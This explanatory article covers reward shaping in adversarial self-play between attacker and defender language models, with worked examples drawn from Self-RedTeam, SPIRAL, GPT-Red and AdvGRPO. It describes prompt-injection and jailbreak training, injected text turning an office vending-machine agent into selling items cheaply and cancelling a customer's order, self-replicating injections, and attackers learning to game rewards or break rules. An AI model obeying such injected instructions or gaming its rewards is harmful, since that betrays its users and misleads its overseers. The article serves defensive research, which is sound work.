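# Reward shaping in zero-sum adversarial training of language-model agents

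## The attacker-defender game and how its players are trained

Adversarial training makes a language model harder to misuse by training it against attacks. In its newer form, a second language model produces the attacks and is trained too. The attacker tries to cause a failure that the designer has defined beforehand, such as the release of a confidential record. The defender tries to prevent that failure while still doing the legitimate work its users ask for. Both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program gives the result of a model's actions a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward shaping adds reward terms that are meant to speed up this learning but are not the real objective, such as a small bonus for an attack that partly succeeds.

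Developers already use the method on production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used that attacker's output in training GPT-5.6.

### Why a fixed set of attacks falls short

In the older procedure, developers collect known attacks, train the model to resist them, and then release it. These collections are small, and Wallace and colleagues report that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them and remain vulnerable to adversaries that adapt. The problem grows over time because, as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes it, an attacker can revise its approach after every failed attempt and gradually learn where the defence fails, while the defence retains nothing from past attacks.

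*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attack templates with attacks that adapt to the defence, using the most successful attack of each kind for each defence. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks. Some of the defences that looked strongest against the templates failed against an adaptive attack up to half the time.

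Self-play is training in which the opponent is a copy of the model, or another model that is learning at the same time. Once the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another, so the attacks the defender practises on keep changing. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could first try its attacks out on the defender, and a model that was itself learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on held-out tests.

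Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, made a similar comparison on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They tested it on the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a public test set. Attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time before this safety training, 50.5% after training on static attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The defender trained on static attacks had looked nearly perfect during training. Self-play made the model slightly less helpful, as it complied with 96.9% of the benign prompts in the same set, compared with 98.8% after training on static attacks. The self-play attacker also produced more varied attacks than one facing a frozen defender.

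Training both sides does not guarantee progress, however. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports an experiment in which the defender reached a perfect score on its own training metric, yet between 57% and 65% of the attacks in the last four iterations still succeeded. Against a fixed defender, the range was 51% to 67%. Each defender update lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, so the result may only reflect too little defender training between rounds.

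### One conversation, three turns

Suppose the defender is an assistant that answers customer enquiries for a parcel company. It has access to the door code of a depot, and failure is defined as the code appearing in one of its replies. The episode has three turns, each consisting of one attacker message and one defender reply. In the first turn, the attacker asks which depot holds a parcel, and the defender answers. In the second, the attacker asks how staff get in after hours, and the defender mentions a keypad, which is more than a customer needs to know. In the third, the attacker asks for the code, and the defender either gives it or declines.

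The judge is the model or program that scores the conversation and so produces the reward. Here a simple program could check whether the code has appeared, but most failures are less clear-cut and need a language model as judge. The judge might also estimate the attack's progress after each turn. For example, it might give 0.2 after the first turn, 0.6 after the second, and then 1 if the defender reveals the code or 0.6 again if it declines.

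A terminal reward is given once, for how the episode ended. If the defender reveals the code, the attacker receives 1 and the defender −1; otherwise both receive 0. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale in its formal account of multi-turn attacks. A per-turn reward is given for a single turn, before or in addition to the terminal reward. For example, the designer might give the attacker 0.1 and the defender −0.1 after the second turn for the mention of the keypad, whatever happens next. The attacker would then finish with 1.1 if the defender reveals the code and 0.1 otherwise, and the defender with −1.1 or −0.1.

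Under either scheme the game is zero-sum, because the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Games whose payoffs add up to another constant are also called zero-sum, because they give the players the same incentives.

Suppose the attacker can make its third request in two ways, A and B, and the defender can thoroughly check a request for only one of them. If the request goes unchecked, the attacker gets the code. The defender can also decline every enquiry about the depot. The attacker's payoffs are as follows, and the defender's are the negatives of these.

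| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks for A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender checks for B | 1 | 0 |
| Defender declines everything | 0 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If we ignore the bottom row for now, checking for A is a best response to training data that contain only type A attacks. The attacker's best response to this defense is B, which then succeeds every time. If the defender switches to checking for B, the attacker goes back to A, and the two can keep switching indefinitely.

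In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. With only the top two rows, both players choose at random with equal odds at equilibrium, and the attack succeeds half the time. When the bottom row is included, the defender can hold the attacker to zero by declining everything. It does so at equilibrium, which means it also refuses every honest customer who asks about the depot.

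La Malfa and colleagues use the minimax theorem, a classical result on zero-sum games, to show that games of this kind always have an equilibrium if the conversation has a fixed number of turns, the set of possible messages is finite, and the players may randomise. Their derivation does not show that training will find the equilibrium.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities are its policy. In a policy-gradient update, the model first attempts a task several times. For each attempt, the training program works out which small changes to the model's parameters would make that text more probable. It applies those changes if the attempt scored above a reference level and the opposite changes if it scored below, in proportion to the difference between the score and the reference level, which is called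 the advantage.

Methods differ mainly in where the reference level comes from. Some train a second network to predict how well the model should do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids that, as *SVoT* (2026) explains, by comparing each attempt with others at the same task. For a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

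that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also limits how far one update can push the probability of any piece of text, and it charges a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

If the attacker attempts the parcel conversation four times, with a reward only at the end of each attempt, and obtains the code once, its rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for multi-agent systems in which every output in an episode receives the same advantage. The harmless opening question is therefore reinforced as strongly as the request that obtained the code. Working out which turns deserve credit for the reward is the problem of credit assignment.

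Under this formula, multiplying every reward in the group by ten, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on its size relative to the other rewards in the group. Suppose the successful attempt and one of the failures each also earned the 0.1 for the keypad. The rewards become 1.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages about 1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. Training still discourages the failed attempt that got halfway, but less than it discourages the other two failures.

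The formula also breaks the symmetry between the players. In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's group consists of several attacks built from the same starting request, and the defender's group of several replies to one attack. Each attack or reply is compared only with others in its group, so the players' updates do not cancel even when their rewards do. *MAGIC* also trains the two models in turns, holding one fixed while updating the other, which approximates a sequence of best responses.

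### Self-RedTeam

The standard example of the zero-sum approach is Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. One model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it receives a harmful or benign seed prompt and rewrites it. It makes a harmful seed less obvious while keeping the same aim, and makes a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As defender, it responds to the rewritten prompt. In both roles, it first writes out reasoning that the opponent never sees. A separate judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

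These labels, together with a check of the output format, determine four reward terms.

| Term | What earns the positive amount | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | The reply is harmless | +, otherwise − | Opposite sign |
| Refusal | The reply refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one | +, otherwise − | Opposite sign |
| Format | The player's own output separates reasoning from answer | +, otherwise − | +, otherwise − |
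| Revision | The rewritten prompt is still harmful or still benign, like its seed | None | +, otherwise − |

The first two terms cancel between the players and form the zero-sum core. The refusal term keeps the defender from treating every prompt as an attack. The other two are shaping terms and do not cancel. Without the revision term, the attacker could win easily by turning a benign seed into a harmful request, or the reverse, and the defender would no longer meet a balanced mix of the two. For the update, Liu and colleagues use Re++, which, like GRPO, needs no second network. They normalise the advantages separately for each role and found this separation particularly important for performance.

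Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both attacker and defender, and the overview of recent systems in *ACEA* (2026) lists designs of both kinds. Wen and colleagues object that the opposite objectives pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender.

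To support their design, Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. Suppose the judge gives unsafe replies −1 and safe ones zero or more, and that at equilibrium some prompt still draws an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time, leaving the defender with −1. Since an equilibrium attacker can't do better by switching strategies, the defender must already be receiving −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so the pair is not at equilibrium. The proof requires that refusal always be available and never score below zero. For the same reason, a game that rewards only safety has an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything.

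One condition for the guarantee is that training converges. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. For multi-turn self-play, La Malfa and colleagues leave convergence guarantees to future work. In Self-RedTeam's training runs, the defender's replies to its own attacker became harmless nearly 100% of the time, but the 37.2% success rate on WildJailbreak shows that such a defender can still be far from replying safely to every prompt.

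The second condition is that "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem still holds if that model labels a harmful reply harmless. Liu and colleagues tested whether their gains depended on one judge by training a 7-billion-parameter model with another, Qwen3Guard. This model outperformed the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures. The result is evidence against simple overfitting to WildGuard, though the two judges may make some of the same mistakes.

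The theorem covers only the zero-sum part of the game. Liu and colleagues treat the format and revision terms as soft versions of rules about which policies are allowed, but because the penalties are finite, the setup matches the theorem only approximately. Wen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only in expectation. A defender that samples its replies can average above zero on a prompt even if a few replies are unsafe, as long as the safe ones score high enough to compensate. Wen and colleagues therefore aim for a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

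### The designer's choices

A Self-RedTeam episode lasts a single turn, so rewarding the turn is the same as rewarding the outcome. In a longer conversation, the designer has to decide when to give rewards. La Malfa and colleagues extend self-play to several turns and combine a final verdict with a score for harmful progress at each turn. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker try out attacks on the defender as it works, then discard those trials and reward only the attack it finally submits.

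The designer must also choose how much weight to give each reward term. In Self-RedTeam, refusing a benign prompt earns the defender the harmfulness reward minus the refusal reward. If the refusal reward is the larger of the two, the total falls below zero and the theorem's assumption about refusal no longer holds. If it is very small, needless refusal barely lowers the defender's reward. Changing the mix of tasks also changes how much safety counts overall. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a set fraction of each defender batch is adversarial, and the rest is benign and has a separate helpfulness reward.

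Papers disagree on whether the game should be zero-sum. On adversarial tasks, *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the defender's reward to one minus the attack's score. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) converts a judge's score from 1 to 5 into complementary rewards, arguing that this coupling stabilises training and prevents degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve at once. Paulus and colleagues think the safety game is not zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is just the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

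Where a program can check whether an instruction was broken, Wallace and colleagues often reward the attacker and defender symmetrically. In most environments, they check separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its user's task, so if the defender resists the attack but fails the task, both players may get no reward.

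## Paying only for the final outcome

The simplest way to reward a longer conversation is to wait until it ends and score the outcome. In the parcel example, the reward would depend only on whether the door code was released, and mentioning the keypad in the second turn would not change it by itself.

### How one reward reaches every turn

Although the reward comes only at the end, training changes the model's behaviour at every turn. Each message can affect later turns and therefore the outcome, so the training program credits each turn with its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the episode. When all the earlier rewards are zero, every turn's reward-to-go equals the terminal reward.

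Let *R* be a player's terminal reward and *b* the reference level. At turn *t*, the player has the conversation so far, *s*ₜ, in front of it and writes the text *y*ₜ. Its policy π has parameters θ. The update from one episode of *T* turns then points in the direction

$$g = (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the parameters that would make that turn's text more probable. The same factor multiplies every term, so a successful attack reinforces the harmless opening question as much as the request for the code.

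This scheme has the advantage of rewarding the real objective. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the attacker's expected reward is its attack success rate, and the update raises that rate on average. The attacker gets no reward for a conversation that looks promising halfway through but fails. The judge also has to decide only whether the defined failure occurred in each episode.

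Rewarding only the final outcome makes the training signal noisy. Suppose the attacker opens half its episodes by asking about a parcel and the other half by asking about opening hours, and the choice doesn't affect the outcome. Over many episodes, the two openings earn the same average reward, so training doesn't consistently favor either. In a small batch, though, one will appear in more successes by chance, and training will reinforce it.

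The same noise also makes it hard to detect the turns that do matter. If asking about after-hours access in the second turn raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, the average rewards with and without that question differ by 0.2. This difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 30 episodes of each kind. The attacker varies its other turns too, and the effect of each variation also has to be estimated from the single reward per episode.

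### When a bonus and a penalty are the same

Under GRPO, when an attempt has only two possible outcomes, an attacker learns the same behavior whether it is rewarded for success or penalized for failure. The table shows a group of ten attempts, two of them successful.

| Reward for success / failure | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
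| +1 / 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 0 / −1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | +2 | −0.5 |

Any other pair of numbers gives the same result, as long as success earns more than failure. If a share *p* of the group succeeds, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The formula no longer contains the rewards themselves. For the same reason, a defender learns exactly as much from a bonus for keeping the code secret as from a penalty for revealing it.

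The two reward schemes are no longer equivalent when there is a third outcome. Suppose three of the eight unsuccessful attempts are invalid because the attacker broke the rules of the exercise, and the designer gives invalid attempts a reward of 0. If success earns +1 and failure 0, an invalid attempt counts as a failure and has an advantage of −0.5. If success earns 0 and failure −1, an invalid attempt counts as a success. The group's mean is then −0.5 and its standard deviation 0.5, so the two real successes and the three invalid attempts all have an advantage of +1, and the attacker learns to break the rules. The designer also has to choose what reward to give when a conversation ends in a draw.

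Discounting makes a bonus for success and a penalty for failure create different incentives. A discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward for every turn before it arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome in the third turn counts for 81% of its value when seen from the first turn, and an outcome in the tenth turn for 39%. An attacker that gets a bonus for success therefore does better by succeeding early. If it gets a penalty for failure instead, every success is worth 0 whenever it happens, and a late failure is better than an early one.

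Even without discounting, episode length can affect the total reward if the designer spreads the reward over the turns. If the attacker loses 0.1 for each turn without the code, it loses 0.3 in a three-turn failure and 1 in a ten-turn failure. A single penalty at the end would be the same for both.

Finally, the label matters if there is no reference level, because training then multiplies each update by the raw reward. With rewards of +1 and 0, only the two successes in the group of ten change the model, whereas with 0 and −1, only the eight failures do. Over many episodes, the two schemes give the same average update, because adding a constant to every reward favours no text over any other, but one can be much noisier. At a 2% success rate, 98% of attempts produce an update under the penalty and 2% under the bonus, so the penalty's updates have roughly 50 times the variance if the individual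 gradients are of similar size.

### Groups that produce no update

If all the attempts in a group end the same way, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. At a 2% success rate, a group of ten attempts has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no success. In those groups, neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything from the outcome, and switching from a bonus to a penalty does not help.

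For a success rate *p* and a group of *G* independent attempts, the probability of a uniform group is (1 − *p*)^*G* + *p*^*G*.

| Attack success rate | Uniform groups of 10 | Uniform groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | practically none |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |

Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but each attempt requires a whole conversation between two models. At a 2% success rate, a group needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

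At this rate, about nine in ten of the groups that contain any success contain exactly one. The successful attempt then has an advantage of +3, and the other nine have about −0.33 each. Training therefore does nothing most of the time and occasionally makes a large update based on a single conversation, crediting its lucky turns along with its skilful ones.

The problem returns when the defender gets good. If the attacker starts out succeeding half the time, almost every group of ten is informative. Once training has brought the rate down to 2%, four groups out of five are uninformative, and if the defender wins every time, both players stop learning from outcomes. The signal also disappears when the attacker nearly always wins. A perfect training score for the defender means only that this attacker no longer finds attacks that work. Other attacks may still succeed, as they did against the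 defender trained on static attacks in the Self-RedTeam comparison.

### SPIRAL: terminal rewards in multi-turn self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through multi-turn self-play, using only terminal rewards. It studied reasoning rather than safety, and the models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, and a draw earned 0. Every move before the end earned 0, and rewards were not discounted, so each of a player's turns was credited with the full final result.

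One model played both sides, with an instruction at the start assigning its role, so the same parameters received both players' updates. The two roles can have different average results, as in tic-tac-toe, where moving first helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average of results for each role in each game, giving 95% weight to the old average and 5% to the latest result. The method subtracts this average from the result to get the advantage and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by a standard deviation.

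If the rewards in the parcel game are +1 and −1 and 2% of attacks succeed, the defender's average reward would settle at 0.96 and the attacker's at −0.96. The advantages would be as follows.

| | Without a reference level | With one for each role |
|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps the code secret | +1 | +0.04 |
| Defender reveals the code | −1 | −1.96 |
| Attacker obtains the code | +1 | +1.96 |
| Attacker fails | −1 | −0.04 |

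Without a reference level, the defender's many routine successes, even careless ones, would produce updates as large as its rare failures. Subtracting the running average prevents this. Because the average carries over from one episode to the next, a rare success stands out even if no other attempt in its batch succeeded. But if the defender always wins, the averages approach 1 and −1 and the advantages shrink to zero, leaving no training signal.

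To test the role baselines, Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model without them. The reasoning it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%. Its gradients fluctuated wildly and then dropped to nearly zero. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the gradients remained stable. The researchers variously report that the collapse happened within 100 updates, at about the 150th and after the 200th. The model that collapsed had no baseline of any kind, so the experiment shows that this training needed one, but not how much it helped to have a separate baseline for each role. The evidence for separating the roles comes from Self-RedTeam, which shares two authors with SPIRAL.

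A second comparison was between training against a fixed model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and self-play. Against Gemini, the learner won 0% of its games at training step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, it won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier at the same steps. Self-play kept the games close to even, where their results are most informative, while the learner facing Gemini had almost no wins to learn from at first. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute that learner's later wins to exploiting Gemini's weaknesses, since its reasoning improved less than in self-play. Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 percentage points.

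It is unclear how much of this carries over to attacks. In SPIRAL's games, two copies of one model have similar chances of winning, but an attacker and a defender have different tasks. The defender may be able to win by refusing everything, so nothing keeps the success rate near 50%. The games are also simple, and Liu, Yu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in more open-ended environments with sparse rewards.

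### GPT-Red: many trials, one payment

GPT-Red gives its attacker a great deal of information before giving it a single reward. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker places in text the model will read, in order to override what the user or developer wants. The attacker can write this text in the chat (a direct injection) or place it in something the model opens while working, such as an email or a web page (an indirect injection).

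1. The training program chooses a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as making the defender send private data to an outsider.
2. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It can then see the defender's response and feedback from judge models, and sometimes how probable each piece of the response was. It can revise the draft and try again, up to a limit.
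3. The attacker submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs of the defender.
4. The program checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid one, for example one that breaks a length limit, earns 0.
5. The program inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program scores the result and updates both models.

The attacker sees the judges' feedback in the second step, but that feedback does not count towards its reward. If the attacker were rewarded for every favourable score during its trials, it would learn to collect favourable scores whether or not they led to a working attack. When the scores are only information, training gives the attacker a reason to follow them only when they predict success.

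Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had earlier rewarded each attempt, rather than only the final outcome, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker also makes repeated attempts and sees its previous ones. They reward each attempt both for succeeding and for differing from those before it. This encourages variety directly, but the reward no longer depends only on whether the attack works.

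Trials also reduce the number of groups without a signal. If each of an attacker's drafts has a 2% chance of working, 20 independent trials produce at least one working draft in about 33% of episodes. If the attacker submits that draft and it works again, only about 2% of groups of ten episodes contain no success, compared with 82% without trials. The improvement is smaller if the draft worked by luck, because the defender generates a new response to the submitted attack.

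An attacker that learns from its trials can do better than this calculation suggests. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that revised one attack over several queries with attackers that spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. Revision succeeded more often, and the gap was widest with many queries. The attacker was a frozen model, so the benefit came from feedback, not training. However, the trials do not solve credit assignment, because the whole search that led to the submitted attack is still judged by one result.

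In Wallace and colleagues' controlled self-play runs, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. The final GPT-Red still sometimes succeeded against every model it had trained against. Wallace and colleagues also varied the defenders, so rewarding only the final outcome does not by itself explain why the signal lasted.

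The final reward can be all-or-nothing or graded. For prompt injections, the attacker earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give assistance its safety rules forbid, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it, so ten failed jailbreaks can earn different rewards. If training used GRPO, however, an attempt that scored 0.1 while the other nine scored zero would have an advantage of +3, the same as if it had fully succeeded.

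### How well GPT-Red's attacks and defenses work

OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. The defender was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios. Being able to query the defender explains part of the gap. An untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender, although GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

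Another test compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 as attackers against a coding agent, with three runs each on ten data-theft tasks outside GPT-Red's training. Both could query the agent and carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Because both attackers had the same tools, this comparison is better evidence for the value of GPT-Red's training.

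In a live test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI also checked for needless refusals and lost capabilities, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the 0.05% figure comes from attacks by GPT-Red, whose output it had also used in training.

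Results were less favourable on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and all agentic coding out of training to use as tests. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though scoring errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, without the additional protections around a deployed model, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

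A low failure rate per attempt can still be a problem if an attacker can try many times. The Decoder, in *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, makes this point about the roughly 3.8% of stronger injections that still work. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Even with a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, the chance would be about 39% after 1,000 attempts.

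None of these comparisons varied the reward rule. They show that an attacker rewarded only for its final submission can become very effective with enough training and feedback, but they don't show that intermediate rewards would have made it weaker. GPT-Red also had less practice with multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than with other prompt injections, so its results provide little evidence about long conversations.

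TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers an August update to the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI publishes its safety tests. The update repeats the 0.05% figure for direct attacks and reports higher failure rates for attacks through tools and external content. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes new rounds of automated testing with the company's latest internal attackers and reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

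In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that attackers of this kind also found injections that spread by making an agent copy them into its own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI found the injections by adding a condition to the attacker's goal, which was that the injection also had to make the model repeat it in its output. OpenAI plans to use this goal in training future models.

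## Scoring every turn

When training rewards only the outcome, most failed conversations provide little or no signal, and every turn of a successful one gets the same credit. A per-turn reward addresses both problems by giving each turn its own score. This score is hard to design because the attacker will learn to raise it whether or not it reflects how much a turn helped.

### Where a turn's score comes from

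The simplest method is to judge each reply on its own. The judge reads the goal of the attack and one reply, and returns a number, such as 0 for a refusal and 1 for full compliance. The score is available immediately, and the judge has only a short text to assess. However, this method can miss a failure that is spread over several replies. If the defender reveals one digit of a four-digit door code in each of four turns, no single reply contains the code, and each may score close to zero.

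A judge can instead read the whole conversation so far and estimate how far the attack has progressed, which would let it detect the accumulating digits. The scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 in the parcel example are estimates of this kind. The designer must then choose whether to reward the level of progress at each turn or only the change. If the defender declines the final request, the levels are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. Rewarding the levels gives the attacker 1.4 for this failure and 1.8 for obtaining the code, because it is rewarded for the keypad twice. Rewarding the changes, which treats progress as a potential, gives it 0.6 for the failure and 1 for obtaining the code.

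A progress score is also a prediction of later success. Asking which depot holds a parcel should score 0.2 only if it makes that success more likely, which depends on how this particular defender behaves. A judge that has only the text can easily overrate a conversation that looks like a familiar attack, or miss an unfamiliar one.

The third method estimates a turn's contribution from final outcomes. The most direct way is to return to the point just before the turn, try two different messages, and let the models finish the conversation many times after each. The difference between the two success rates is the turn's estimated contribution. The judge only has to recognise the final failure, but the method takes a lot of compute. Detecting an effect as large as that of the after-hours question would require about 60 continuations for that one turn.

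An option that uses fewer resources is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. A turn's contribution is then how much it changes the prediction. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, uses no critic and instead compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes. This works in a puzzle where positions recur, but free conversations rarely repeat exactly. In self-play, a critic's predictions go out of date whenever the opponent learns.

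In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) explains when replaying a turn gives a valid estimate of its effect. The original turn and the chosen alternative must start from the same restored state, continue under the same conditions, and have their outcomes scored by the same rule. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the turn's effect relative to that alternative. Zhang treats scores from judges and critics as proxies for this effect unless someone has checked them against such continuations.

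Past conversations alone can be misleading about which actions helped. An attacker might ask politely only when its private reasoning has already identified a weakness. Polite requests would then succeed more often even if politeness made no difference or made success less likely. Zhang proves that when part of the state is hidden, the visible text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. This matters for designs like Self-RedTeam, which hide each player's reasoning from the other.

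### AdvGRPO's turn rewards

AdvGRPO, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, judges each reply on its own. The attacker writes a message, reads the defender's reply and then writes the next message, for up to three turns in training. After each reply, a judge model, GPT-4.1, gives three marks from 0 to 10. These cover how well the reply matches the attack's goal (*a*), how harmful its content is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The attack score is

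$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A reply with marks of 10, 8 and 6 scores 0.7. A reply unrelated to the goal scores zero, however harmful or detailed it is. Because the formula adds harm and detail, a reply with full marks for relevance and detail but none for harm still scores 0.5.

Each turn becomes a separate training example, with its own attack score as the reward. A message that the target model refuses earns almost nothing even if the next message succeeds, and a message that it complies with keeps its reward however the episode ends. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, because a message gets no credit for what it makes possible later.

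The episode ends early if the attack score exceeds 0.9, so the attacker can't keep collecting rewards for a goal it has already reached. Early stopping also affects the comparison within a group. AdvGRPO runs four multi-turn episodes for each goal and pools their turns into a group of up to 12 examples. If one attack succeeds in its first turn and the other three fail after three turns each, the group contains one success and nine failures. With scores of 1 and 0, the successful turn has an advantage of +3. If whole episodes were scored instead, one success among four would have an advantage of +1.73.

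The attacker has a second reward for the quality of its own messages. The judge marks whether they stay faithful to the goal, follow the assigned strategy and read coherently. In multi-turn training, the judge reads all the attacker's messages as a series and assesses how they progress and escalate. This cumulative scoring can reward a good build-up that the attack score misses. It also gives the attacker something to learn from early in training, when nearly every attack fails. Attackers that reason before writing have a third reward for reasoning that is concise, committed to the task and faithful to the goal. A few rule-based checks can override the judge's scores.

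### Combining several rewards

The attack score has a weight of 1, and the other two rewards have weights of 0.5 each. AdvGRPO combines them using GDPO, which first applies GRPO's normalisation to each reward separately, then adds the weighted results and normalises the sums again across the whole training batch. If training added the weighted scores before computing the advantages, a reward that varied little within the group would have little influence.

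The table shows the effect on four attempts with an attack score and a message score, treating the four as the whole batch.

| Attempt | Attack score | Message score | Advantage if scores are added first | Advantage if scores are normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.09 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.09 | +1.34 |

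Attempts 1 and 2 both fail, but the second has better messages. Their advantages differ by only 0.20 if the scores are added first, but by 0.89 if they are normalised first. With normalisation first, multiplying every message score by ten would leave the last column unchanged, so the designer controls the message reward's influence only through its weight.

Separate normalisation can also amplify noise. If the message scores were 0.60 and 0.61 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, the last column would be nearly identical, even though the judge might not reproduce such a small difference on a second reading.

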